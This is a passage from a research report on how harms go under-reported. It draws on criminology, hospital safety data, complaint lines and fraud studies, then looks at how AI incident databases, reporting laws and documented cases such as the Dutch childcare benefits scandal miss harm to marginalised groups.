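Inattention would be more dangerous if offenders took advantage of it. Criminologists have discussed this mainly in connection with serial killers, who often kill sex workers, homeless people and runaways. Steven Egger called such victims the "less-dead", because society had placed little value on them while they were alive. Kenna Quinet argued that official figures undercount serial murder because they omit the "missing missing", people whose disappearance nobody reports. Quinet also found that US serial killers who targeted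 sex workers had more victims on average than those who did not.

Some killers have said that they chose victims for this reason. Gary Ridgway, who pleaded guilty in 2003 to murdering 48 women in Washington State, said he picked prostitutes partly because nobody would report them missing quickly, if at all. He also said he chose them because he hated them and could easily pick them up without anyone noticing. Ridgway escaped arrest for two decades and may have exaggerated how carefully he planned to avoid it, but his statement is direct evidence that at least one offender considered the chance of detection.

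It is much harder to tell how common this is, because police neglect can produce the same pattern even if killers don't choose victims for that reason. In an invented example, 100 killers attack people whose deaths police investigate thoroughly, and another 100 attack people whose deaths police neglect. Each killer keeps to one kind of victim and continues until arrested.

| | Well-investigated victims | Neglected victims |
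|---|---|---|
| Killers | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of arrest after each killing | 50% | 10% |
| Killers who reach a second victim | 50 | 90 |
| Total victims of those killers | 150 | 990 |

In this example, equal numbers of killers started with neglected people and with the other group, but neglected people make up 87% of serial killers' victims. This is partly because, after a single murder, police catch half of the killers who started with the other group, so those killers never count as serial killers. A criminologist who studied only serial killers would wrongly conclude that killers strongly prefer neglected victims.

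Another explanation is that sex workers are easier to attack, whether or not anyone would look for them, because their work involves getting into strangers' cars. In the terms used for AI, their exposure is higher.

Five of the 194 news articles that Slakoff and Fradella collected were about victims who were sex workers. One described Shannan Gilbert as "a missing New Jersey prostitute", and another quoted a district attorney who blamed Megan Waterman's murder on her work. Such descriptions may make readers care less about the victims, but they don't show why the killer chose Waterman.

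To tell whether killers choose neglected victims or are just caught less often when they kill them, a study would need to look at the first victims of everyone who killed strangers, including killers whom police caught immediately. If killers prefer people nobody would miss, that preference should show in their first killings, before differences in arrest rates have had any effect. The study would still have to account for how easily killers could reach different groups of people, and it would miss killings that police never solved or discovered, which are probably most common among neglected victims.

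The distinction matters less for the victims than for the theory. In the example, neglect alone leads to 1,000 deaths in one group and 200 in the other, including the victims of killers who killed only once. This is the failure-to-correct mechanism, except that the correction is an arrest instead of a repair.

### From victims to AI incidents

The evidence that attention changes what officials do is strong enough to expect a similar effect on AI developers, at least for moderately serious faults. A developer that knows of more faults than its engineers can fix will fix the disastrous ones anyway and may never fix the trivial ones. News coverage could determine which of the others get fixed. If journalists write less about some groups, the developer would then take longer to fix the faults that harm those groups, even though it knew about all of them.

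Researchers could test whether public attention speeds up fixes by comparing similar AI faults that became public in busy and quiet news weeks. If attention does speed up fixes, developers should have fixed the faults from quiet weeks sooner. The comparison requires that the timing of disclosure not depend on how serious the fault is. This is harder to ensure for AI faults than for natural disasters, because a company can hold back bad news until a busy day, and it has most reason to do so when the fault is serious. The test would work best for faults that outsiders disclosed on dates the company did not control.

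There is much less evidence that people who misuse AI seek out victims who will get little attention. A long-running scam against recent migrants might reflect such a choice, or it might have lasted because police ignored the complaints. Because AI misuse can leave a written record, investigators who obtain an offender's target lists and instructions to a chatbot can check whether the offender asked for people who live alone, fear the authorities or are unlikely to complain.

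## Comparisons of reported harm with measured harm

Hospitals, city governments and consumer agencies learn about much of the harm they deal with from reports people file. In a few cases, researchers have also had a second measure of the same harm, but AI incident records mostly lack such a measure.

The comparison usually relies on a *rate ratio*, which is one group's rate of events divided by another's. A ratio of 0.90 means the first group's rate is 10% lower, and 1.20 means it is 20% higher. The reported rate depends on how often harm occurs and how often somebody reports it, while the measured rate should depend only on how often harm occurs. If a group's rate ratio is 0.90 for reported harm and 1.20 for measured harm, its harms are 0.75 times as likely to be reported as the other group's (0.90/1.20). This calculation works only if the measurement catches the same share of each group's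 harms and covers the same kinds of harm as the reports.

### Safety events in a Boston hospital

*Inpatient patient safety events in vulnerable populations* (Schulson, Novack and colleagues, 2020) compared two records of events that harmed or could have harmed patients. The records covered 141,877 adult stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between October 2014 and December 2018.

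One record came from a voluntary system in which employees report anything from a fall to a missed dose. The other came from software that searched electronic records for nine kinds of event, such as an infection caught in hospital or dangerously low blood sugar in a patient on insulin. A nurse checked the software against the records of 237 intensive-care admissions and found that it had missed no harms and that 93% of the harms it flagged were real.

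Staff reported at least one event in 10.6% of stays, and the software flagged at least one in 4.6%. The table's rate ratios are adjusted for age, diagnosis, severity of illness, length of stay and other characteristics. The last column, which is not in the study, divides the first ratio by the second.

| Group | Compared with | Voluntary reports | Automated detection | Relative chance of a report |
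|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | White patients | 0.96 | 1.11 | 0.86 |
| Latino patients | White patients | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Asian patients | White patients | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Patients with limited English | Other patients | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Patients on Medicaid or uninsured | Other patients | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Latino patients, Asian patients and patients with limited English had statistically significantly fewer voluntary reports, but no clear difference in automatically detected events. Black patients had more automatically detected events, but no clear difference in voluntary reports. Schulson and colleagues conclude that staff probably under-report events affecting some of these groups.

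Establishing under-reporting requires testing whether a group's ratio in the voluntary reports differs from its ratio in the automated record. A clear difference in one record and none in the other is not enough, because automated events were rarer and the estimates for them are less precise. Judging by the published margins of error, and treating the two estimates as independent, the shortfall in reports is clear for Black patients, whose voluntary reports looked almost normal, and only just clear for Latino patients. The shortfalls for Asian patients and for patients with limited English could be due to chance.

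The result for limited English weakens further in the appendix, where Schulson and colleagues analyse race, insurance and language together. The ratio becomes 0.92 in voluntary reports and 0.94 in automated detection, so these patients had slightly fewer events in both records and hardly any shortfall in reports relative to detected events. The figures for Black patients barely change. Within the limited-English group, the ratios suggest under-reporting for Spanish speakers (0.90 in voluntary reports and 1.10 in automated detection) but not for Chinese speakers (0.85 and 0.81).

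The two records also count different things. Black patients might really suffer more of the infections and medication problems that the software looks for, but no more of the falls and communication failures that staff report. Schulson and colleagues think this explanation is less likely because earlier research found more obstetric complications among minority patients and those with limited English, and such complications should appear in voluntary reports.

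The study's counts imply that staff reported something in only a third of the stays in which the software flagged something, or about 2,200 stays. A cleaner test would compare across groups how often staff also reported the events that the software flagged.

### Evidence from other hospitals

The Boston study covers a single hospital. A 2023 scoping review of 23 studies cautiously reached a similar conclusion, that staff may report a smaller share of the events affecting patients from minority groups, and that these patients may also suffer serious events more often. It also found that voluntary systems consistently record fewer events than automated ones. Boston looks like an exception to this pattern, probably because its software searched for only nine kinds of event.

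Some studies have no second measure of harm, so they compare each group's share of reports with its share of patients. *Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* examined 2,405 reports about obstetric and gynaecological patients at one hospital. Asian patients accounted for 4.3% of the reports against an expected 5.5%, but most other groups had about as many as expected. By contrast, Black patients were overrepresented in reports at a hospital described in AONL's *Joint Commission journal releases special issue on health equity* (2024), a notice from an organisation of nursing leaders. They accounted for 43.2% of reported incidents there but 36.5% of the people giving birth.

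That is about a third more reports per birth for Black patients than for everyone else, but harm to Black patients could still be under-reported. If Black patients at that hospital suffered twice as much harm as others, a third more reports would mean that staff were only two thirds as likely to report each harm to a Black patient.

Hospitals also miss much of the harm to every group. OR Manager's *Nearly half of hospital patient harm events go unreported, OIG reveals* (2025) describes a federal inspector general's review of 299 harm events in a national sample of 770 Medicare patients. Hospitals had failed to capture 49% of them. If this figure held for white patients and the Boston ratio for Black patients applied nationally, hospitals would miss about 56% of harms to Black patients. Most of that underreporting would therefore be common to both groups.

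### Repeat reports to city complaint lines

Cities seldom have an independent record of fallen branches, so Liu and colleagues used repeat reports to estimate how quickly New Yorkers report problems with street trees. Suppose ten branches lie in the street for a combined 60 days between the first report and the city's inspection, and residents send 20 more reports in that time. That is an average of one report every three days for each branch, so the first report probably also took about three days to arrive.

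The number of reports from an area doesn't show how readily its residents report problems, because an area with few reports may have few fallen branches or few people who call. Liu and colleagues found a slightly negative relationship between their estimates of how readily residents report and the number of reported problems per tree, so an official who assumed that areas with many reported problems were the readiest to report would have been wrong more often than right.

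The largest differences were geographical, with reports of similar tree problems arriving three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Race had a smaller association with reporting speed. Reporting was 5.8% faster where the white share of residents was one standard deviation higher, and about 4% slower where the Black share was one standard deviation higher. Two areas four standard deviations apart in white share would differ by only about 26%. Population density had a stronger association than either racial share, presumably because more people walk past each tree in dense areas.

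Liu and colleagues also analysed more than 900,000 reports in Chicago. As in New York, areas with more Black residents reported problems more slowly, but some other characteristics were related to reporting speed differently than in New York. They checked the method against storms, whose dates are known. The model treats about two thirds of problems as ones that would draw no repeat report during the period, and assumes that this share is the same everywhere. If the share varies between areas, the estimated delays will be wrong.

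### Fraud victims and the complaints they file

Surveys can find fraud victims whether or not they complained. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used three surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). About 45% of victims had complained to somebody other than family or friends, most often the seller. Overall, 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, but the share was about 20% for debt-relief fraud and under 1% for fraudulent weight-loss products. More educated victims were more likely to complain. Latinos were less likely to complain, but the differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall.

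Raval used companies' lists of victims and found much larger gaps after controlling for each postcode's income, education, age and other characteristics. Complaints per victim were 61% lower in an entirely Black postcode than in one with no Black residents, and 43% lower in an entirely Hispanic postcode than in one with no Hispanic residents. In eight of the nine fraud cases, the estimated drop for Black postcodes was between 49% and 88%. In the ninth, an imposter scam, it was 18% and could have been due to chance. In two cases, estimated complaints per victim were higher for Hispanic postcodes, but these estimates were imprecise.

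Anderson and Raval may disagree because they counted different kinds of complaints. Anderson's comparison of groups included complaints to sellers and banks, while Raval counted complaints that reached a database used by law enforcement. A victim who complains to the seller but never contacts an agency counts as complaining in the first study but not in the second. Raval also knew only where people lived, and the few people who complained from a mostly Black postcode may not have been typical of its residents.

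Raval's selection of cases probably understates the problem. Each fraud had drawn at least 150 complaints and had already led to legal action, so the sample excludes any fraud that no victim reported.

Complaint rates varied even more with the kind of fraud than with the victims' race. Complaints per 1,000 victims ranged from 0.35 to 7.3 in the five cases with average losses of about $110 or less, and from 28 to 144 in the four with average losses of about $500 or more. Anyone who compared small frauds in one community with large frauds in another would mistake this difference for a difference between the communities.

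Correcting for unequal reporting can reverse a conclusion. In 2015, people in almost entirely Hispanic postcodes filed about half as many fraud complaints per head as people in postcodes with no Hispanic residents. After Raval weighted the complaints by how rarely victims in such places complain, the estimated rate of fraud was about 10% higher in the almost entirely Hispanic postcodes than in those with no Hispanic residents, and close to 50% higher where between a quarter and a half of residents were Hispanic. These estimates assume that people are as ready to complain about fraud in general as they were in nine particular cases.

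### How much harm the gaps can hide

In Boston, Black patients could suffer about 16% more events than white patients without voluntary reports showing any difference. For fraud, an entirely Black postcode could have about two and a half times as many victims as one with no Black residents and still produce the same number of complaints. That comparison is extreme, and Raval's correction for a typical majority-Black postcode is a factor of about two. In New York, the gap is in how quickly people report. A slow report leaves a dangerous tree standing longer, but the tree may still be recorded.

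Low income made less difference than race, except in air monitoring. Patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, had nearly the same ratio in both Boston records. The poverty rate made no clear difference to reporting speed in New York. Doubling a postcode's median income raised complaints per fraud victim by 31%. Air monitoring missed a larger share of hotspot residents in low-income areas, but not among people of colour. Studies of who goes unnoticed therefore can't use income and race as proxies for each other.

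Under-reporting and extra harm also did not always occur together. Black patients in Boston had both, as did heavily Black communities by Raval's estimates. Spanish-speaking patients had a shortfall in reports but not clearly more automatically detected events.

### Staff, victims and institutions

Employees file the voluntary reports in Boston, so patients' reluctance to complain cannot directly explain the gap. It may contribute indirectly, because staff learn of subtle problems from patients who speak up, and Schulson and colleagues suggest that white English speakers find this easier. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Racial bias can affect how patient safety events are reported* quotes safety specialists who suspect that unconscious bias and clinicians' fear of the consequences of reporting contribute too. *Bringing the equity lens to patient safety event reporting* (Gandhi, Schulson and Thomas,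 2023) warns that reports from patients are also subject to bias, so asking patients instead would not necessarily solve the problem.

Raval tested several reasons why fraud victims might not complain. If they did not know they had been cheated, or where to complain, the gap should be smaller when losses ran to thousands of dollars. For Black postcodes, it grew from 52% in cases with small losses to 80% in cases with large ones. For Hispanic postcodes, it fell from 76% to 47%, which is still substantial. Language barriers and fear of immigration officials also explain the gap poorly, because the Hispanic gap disappeared in areas where half the residents were born abroad, though that estimate is imprecise.

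Raval also argues against mistrust of government as an explanation, since complaints to Better Business Bureaus, which are private, showed a gap too. But the gap for Black postcodes was 82% in government complaints and 51% in complaints to the bureaus, so mistrust of government may account for part of it. Raval's preferred explanation is lower trust in other people and in society generally, but the evidence for this is limited.

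Complaint rates may also depend on which institution receives the complaints. In a wider analysis of consumer complaints, Raval found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received complaints from Black areas at much higher rates than the FTC or the Better Business Bureaus did. This could reflect how people see the agency or its focus on finance, since Black communities also filed many more complaints about finance.

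Institutions can sometimes narrow the gap in outcomes without changing who reports. Liu and colleagues estimated that for the most dangerous tree problems, cutting inspection and repair times to one day each would bring New York's slower boroughs roughly level with Brooklyn. Matching Manhattan would also require faster reporting, or inspectors who look for problems before anyone reports them. Many hospitals cannot yet tell whether they have a gap. Tim McDonald, a safety officer at a company that sells reporting software, told the Betsy Lehman Center that fewer than 3% of 400 health care organisations he had surveyed linked their records of harm to full demographic information about patients.

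## How AI incidents are recorded, and which are missed

Researchers could detect under-reporting in hospitals and fraud cases because they had a second measure of the harm. For AI, they mostly have collections of news stories. The two best known are the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which software compiles, and the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, and 1,460 incidents in the database.

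### Six filters between a harm and a database

As described earlier, Mengesha and colleagues set four conditions for an incident to reach a public database. These are the first four of six filters. In a hypothetical case, tenant-screening software confuses a woman with a stranger who has a record of unpaid rent, and a landlord turns her down.

1. **Detection.** She has to find out that something went wrong. The landlord may tell her only that the flat has gone.
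2. **Attribution.** She, or somebody helping her, has to realise that the software made the mistake and the landlord merely relied on it.
3. **Recording.** Somebody has to create and keep evidence, such as a copy of the screening report.
4. **Disclosure.** The evidence has to reach a person who will report it, such as a journalist or a lawyer.
5. **Capture.** The database's software or volunteers have to find the published account.
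6. **Scope.** The account has to fit the database's definition of an incident, which includes showing that the software counts as AI.

If there are six filters instead of four, and half of the incidents that reach each filter get through it, only 1.6% of incidents enter the database (0.5⁶).

An average can hide large differences in how likely incidents are to be recorded. Suppose half of all incidents have a 90% chance of passing each of six filters and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at the first filter is 50%, but about 27% of all incidents enter the database, compared with 1.6% if every incident had a 50% chance at each filter. Almost all the recorded incidents come from the first half, because only one in a million from the second half passes every filter. A database can therefore include a substantial share of all incidents and still contain almost nothing about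 some people.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI, so Mengesha and colleagues use their judgment to rank incidents by how likely they are to be included. Sudden, dramatic and obviously AI-related harms to well-resourced, English-speaking individuals rank highest. Algorithmic bias cases that reach the courts and incidents that academic surveys uncover rank in the middle. Slow, diffuse harms in unregulated fields, such as their hypothetical credit-scoring case, rank lowest. The ranking is plausible, but a database can't confirm it because it lacks the incidents at the bottom.

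Some evidence suggests that companies disclose very few AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents from three databases with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the 1,901 incidents they could match to a company's filings, the company had reported 33, or 1.7%. These filings are meant for investors, so a company may reasonably leave out an incident that costs it little.

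Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether the companies had disclosed the general type of risk, either before the incident or in the next filing. The companies had done neither for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society at large. Companies that only used the AI system were less likely to have warned of a risk beforehand than companies that supplied it (24% against 58%). The landlord in the example would probably file nothing. In 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents in the full collection, none of the companies involved was registered with the Commission.

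People may also hide incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* suggests that workers and students conceal their unauthorised use of AI, so harm from it may be common but rarely reported. Developers also have little reason to publish the faults they find during testing.

### How the OECD's software selects incidents

The OECD's AI incident monitor takes its material from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. The monitor receives only events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning or facial recognition. A report that hundreds of families have lost their housing benefit may therefore never reach the monitor if the reporter didn't know an algorithm was involved.

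OpenAI's language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The smaller GPT-4o mini reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o checks the rest. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label. If one newspaper reports a victim but two others describe only a possible danger, the event is labelled a hazard. Harms that several outlets have confirmed are therefore more likely to be recorded as incidents.

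Another model writes a title and summary and lists the kinds of people affected. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. This gives outlets in smaller countries a fairer chance of being chosen than a single world ranking would. The ranking affects how the entry describes the event, but not whether the event is included. If only a local paper reported that most of the victims were migrants, the entry may not mention migrants. The description can also miss victims whom reporters identify later, because the software writes it when it adds the event.

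Finally, the software compares each new event with the ten most similar entries and merges it with any that match. It gathers articles about an event for only four days, so a death that leads to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement could still produce several entries, while a harm covered in a single article produces at most one. Prominent harms are more likely both to enter the monitor and to be counted more than once.

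The amount of repetition is probably large but hard to establish. Allmendinger and colleagues screened out reports without actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents that came from the monitor alone. That is a third fewer than the 9,218 that Mengesha and colleagues counted earlier in the year, although some of those removed were real incidents that the other databases also held.

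The OECD gives two different figures for how many incidents or hazards its monitor detects each day. One is around 10, out of about 1,000 AI events analysed, and the other is 30. At 30 a day, the monitor would have added about 16,000 entries between November 2024, when the current method began, and May 2026. That is more than the 14,530 it held in total, so the higher figure can't have applied throughout. It might describe recent months, or events before the software merges them.

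The OECD's language models may also misclassify more of the harms reported in languages other than English. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues used a different OpenAI model to extract the actions people took after AI incidents (*When AI Fails, What's Next?*, 2026). When they checked 100 articles, about 13% of the extracted statements were not faithful to the source, and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles. This is only a hint, because the OECD's models do a simpler task.

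Changes in the monitor's totals are also hard to interpret. OECD's *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends*, a presentation of the system, reports that the number of incidents has risen while their share of all AI news events has stayed stable. The increase could come from wider use of AI, more reporting about it, or both. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some themes are losing their share of coverage. A theme's share can fall because journalists write more about something else, even if the harm continues unchanged.

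### What volunteers contribute

The AI Incident Database depends on people to submit articles and on editors to review them. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them (84%) from 123 named contributors. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The most active were current or former editors.

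Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, so what the database includes depends largely on what their newspapers choose to cover. Richards and colleagues describe the reports as almost exclusively in English. Some contributors search for more articles with keyword alerts and translation software, but a few people working in their spare time can't follow the world's press.

A small group of contributors can also counteract the usual bias towards prominent events. Seven incidents in the data that Richards and colleagues studied involved ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire. The researchers suspect that this number partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors. If so, those editors recorded a type of harm that other contributors might have overlooked. The database's contents therefore depend partly on what interests its most active volunteers, and the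 direction of its bias can change when those volunteers change.

How much time contributors have also affects what gets recorded. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a drop in reports in 2022 to data collection, not to a real decline in incidents. One frequent contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped adding articles about an incident when the articles offered nothing new or time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received.

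### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm covers 2024 and 2025, and they compared it with both databases.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
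| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The last row is calculated from their totals. Harmful responses rose by two thirds, but the number of conversations in which they could occur tripled, so the rate fell by about 44%. Mengesha and colleagues also conclude that the rate fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level, although they write the division as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3.

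The raw entries would have given a very different impression. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 to 77, but most were duplicates or general stories about chatbots and mental health. In the AI Incident Database, a language model estimated that the 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of that estimate came from two broad stories, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

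The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures to all chatbots and also makes other assumptions. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to both years. From OpenAI's test results, they also assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

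Those tests used "challenging" conversations, so the assumed percentages are probably too high for ordinary ones. The fall in the rate also relies on OpenAI's measurement of its own improvements, which the researchers applied to companies that may not have made any. When they allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they estimated only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while the rate fell.

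Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would have been 40,000 harmful responses in 2025, far more than the individual cases in either database. But the estimate doesn't show whose conversations they were. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, who are also frequent users of companion chatbots. Teenagers might face a higher rate of harm, have more such conversations, or attract more coverage when they die. A single national figure based on ChatGPT can't distinguish between these possibilities.

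### Who appears in the records

Counts of victims depend on which incidents researchers include. Among the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, 39% harmed members of the public going about ordinary life, 35% harmed users and 34% harmed vulnerable individuals. Some incidents are in more than one category. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* examined 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most of these harmed people who were not using the system, and malicious use was the most common cause. The paper cites an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found that most victims were users.

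Workers are a useful test of how incidents are recorded because their interests don't always make the news. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found 600 US incidents between January 2023 and August 2024 that the OECD's monitor labelled as affecting workers. The monitor marked 35% of these as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents. In arts and entertainment, the figure was 70%. The monitor labelled few or none of the incidents in construction, food and drink, or hospitality as affecting workers.

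This may mean that employers in those industries used little AI. It could also mean that actors and writers worried about their future get newspaper coverage more easily than hotel cleaners who already work to schedules set by software. To tell which, we would need to know how many workers in each industry were subject to AI systems. The AI Incident Database was even harder to use because it had no label for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents by keyword and identified 57 in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk.

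None of these studies adjusts its counts for exposure, so none can show that one group suffers a higher rate of harm than another. The OECD's entries also have country labels, but a count by country would have the same problem and would partly reflect how much of each country's press Event Registry covers.

Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that, once an incident is public, companies respond more fully to organisations than to individual users. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages, the company answered criticism with a blog post. When the company harmed an organisation in a later case, it opened an official inquiry within a month. The few substantial responses to harmed users usually came after authorities had applied existing trading or data protection laws. The researchers found only one response among the incidents in which a government had used a known developer's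 system on the public, although some of those incidents involved wrongful arrests.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had any tagged response, and only five of the tagged reports were official statements that met the database's definition. In one counterexample, fake nude images of schoolgirls in New Jersey drew one of the strongest public reactions, and the girls' parents organised and pressed for new laws. As Popchanovska and colleagues point out, news articles seldom mention fixes that engineers make inside a company, so a user whose complaint led to such a fix would appear to have received no response.

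### News about AI risks in six countries

If journalists in different countries concentrate on different risks, databases built from their articles will differ too. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected online articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 and used a language model to identify the negative effects described in them. The final sample contained 12,385 articles, about 64% of them from the United States. For three of the seven types of risk, the table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each type.

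| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Most of these differences are too large to be due to chance, but they don't measure harm. Discrimination by AI might be rarer in India than in South Africa, or Indian newspapers might give it less space. The study used only English-language outlets, so it left out what Indians read in Hindi, Tamil and other languages. It also used only the articles that the researchers could download for free, 31,252 of the 178,172 they found.

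A database that counts only the type of risk can also hide who the supposed victims are. In the United States, right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning outlets often meant that chatbots or content moderators were biased against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones wrote about subjects like mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour.

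### What companies must report by law

A legal duty to report incidents could make records less dependent on news coverage, because it applies whether or not a journalist is interested. The main AI-specific duties are as follows.

| Law | Who must report | When the duty starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Without undue delay |
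| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Formally August 2026, but see below | 2 to 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | January 2027 | 72 hours |

Article 73 matters most for marginalized people because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. A serious incident under the Act can be a death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure. It can also be a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring system could qualify even if nobody is injured. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless criticise the definition for excluding many harms that most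 people would call serious.

According to the trade site AI CERTs, the European Commission's draft guidance sets a reporting deadline of two days for widespread infringements and disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for deaths and fifteen days for other serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says that Article 73 applies from August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, as the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that duties for these systems fall due in 2027 and 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before then.

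Article 55 already applies, but only to general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Its law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a model's errors led lenders to wrongly refuse loans to 10,000 people, its developer would not have to report this under either state's law.

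Most of the individual reports will stay unpublished. California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary from 2027, but it will be anonymous and aggregated. In Europe, the reports go to different authorities that have no duty to combine them. The July amendments may help a little. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will now supervise systems that are built on a provider's own general-purpose model or are inside very large online platforms and search engines, and receive their serious incident reports.

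These duties depend less on salience than a news database does, but they don't remove the early filters. A company can report only what it knows about, and it may first learn of an error from a complaint or a newspaper. In the example where each filter passes half of the incidents that reach it, a law that made disclosure and capture certain would still leave the detection, attribution, recording and scope filters. The share of incidents reaching the authority would rise from 1.6% to only 6.25%.

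Article 72 of the AI Act may improve detection, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their systems perform in use. But it doesn't prescribe how they should analyse the data, so a provider could look only at the average error rate and not at the rates for each language and nationality.

Reporting duties also depend on where a system is sold. The amended EU AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, but not the systems they sell only in Kenya. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York that required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. In most of the world, the record of AI harm therefore still depends on journalists, courts and volunteers.

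Keeping the reports confidential may also weaken their effect on companies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in public financial filings. A confidential report can still lead to an investigation, but it puts no public pressure on the company, and outside researchers can't use it to compare harms between groups.

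## Documented cases of AI harm and who was harmed

Incident databases hold thousands of short entries. Far fewer cases have led to official inquiries, lawsuits or long investigations, which can establish when the harm began, who suffered it and how it became public.

### Automated decisions about benefits

Four governments used automated systems that helped to wrongly accuse people of fraud or of owing money, or to cut off their benefits. People often call all four AI, but two only applied fixed rules.

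| System | People affected | Start | How it became widely known | End | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, childcare benefit | Tens of thousands of parents | 2004 | Ombudsman's report in 2017, press from 2018 | 2019 | Officials' decisions, aided from 2013 by a self-learning risk model |
| Australia, Robodebt | About 433,000 | 2015 | Claimants and press, from December 2016 | November 2019 | Fixed arithmetic |
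| Michigan, MiDAS | At least 20,000 | October 2013 | Lawyers and press, 2015 | August 2015 | Fixed rules |
| Telangana (India), Samagra Vedika | At least 15,000 households | 2016 | Court case in 2022, press in 2024 | Still in use in early 2024 | Software that links records about the same person, partly with machine learning |

The Dutch childcare benefits case lasted longest. Tax officials stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The tax office also admitted that it had singled out 11,000 people for extra checks because they had a second nationality. A lawyer for some of the parents was challenging the decisions by 2014, but the Dutch House of Representatives did not publish its inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice*,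 until December 2020. The cabinet resigned a month later.

AI in the strict sense played a limited part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model, trained on past cases, that scored applications for risk and gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. These scores determined which applications officials checked. Officials demanded full repayment because they read the law strictly, so an unbiased model would have changed who was harmed without necessarily reducing the total harm.

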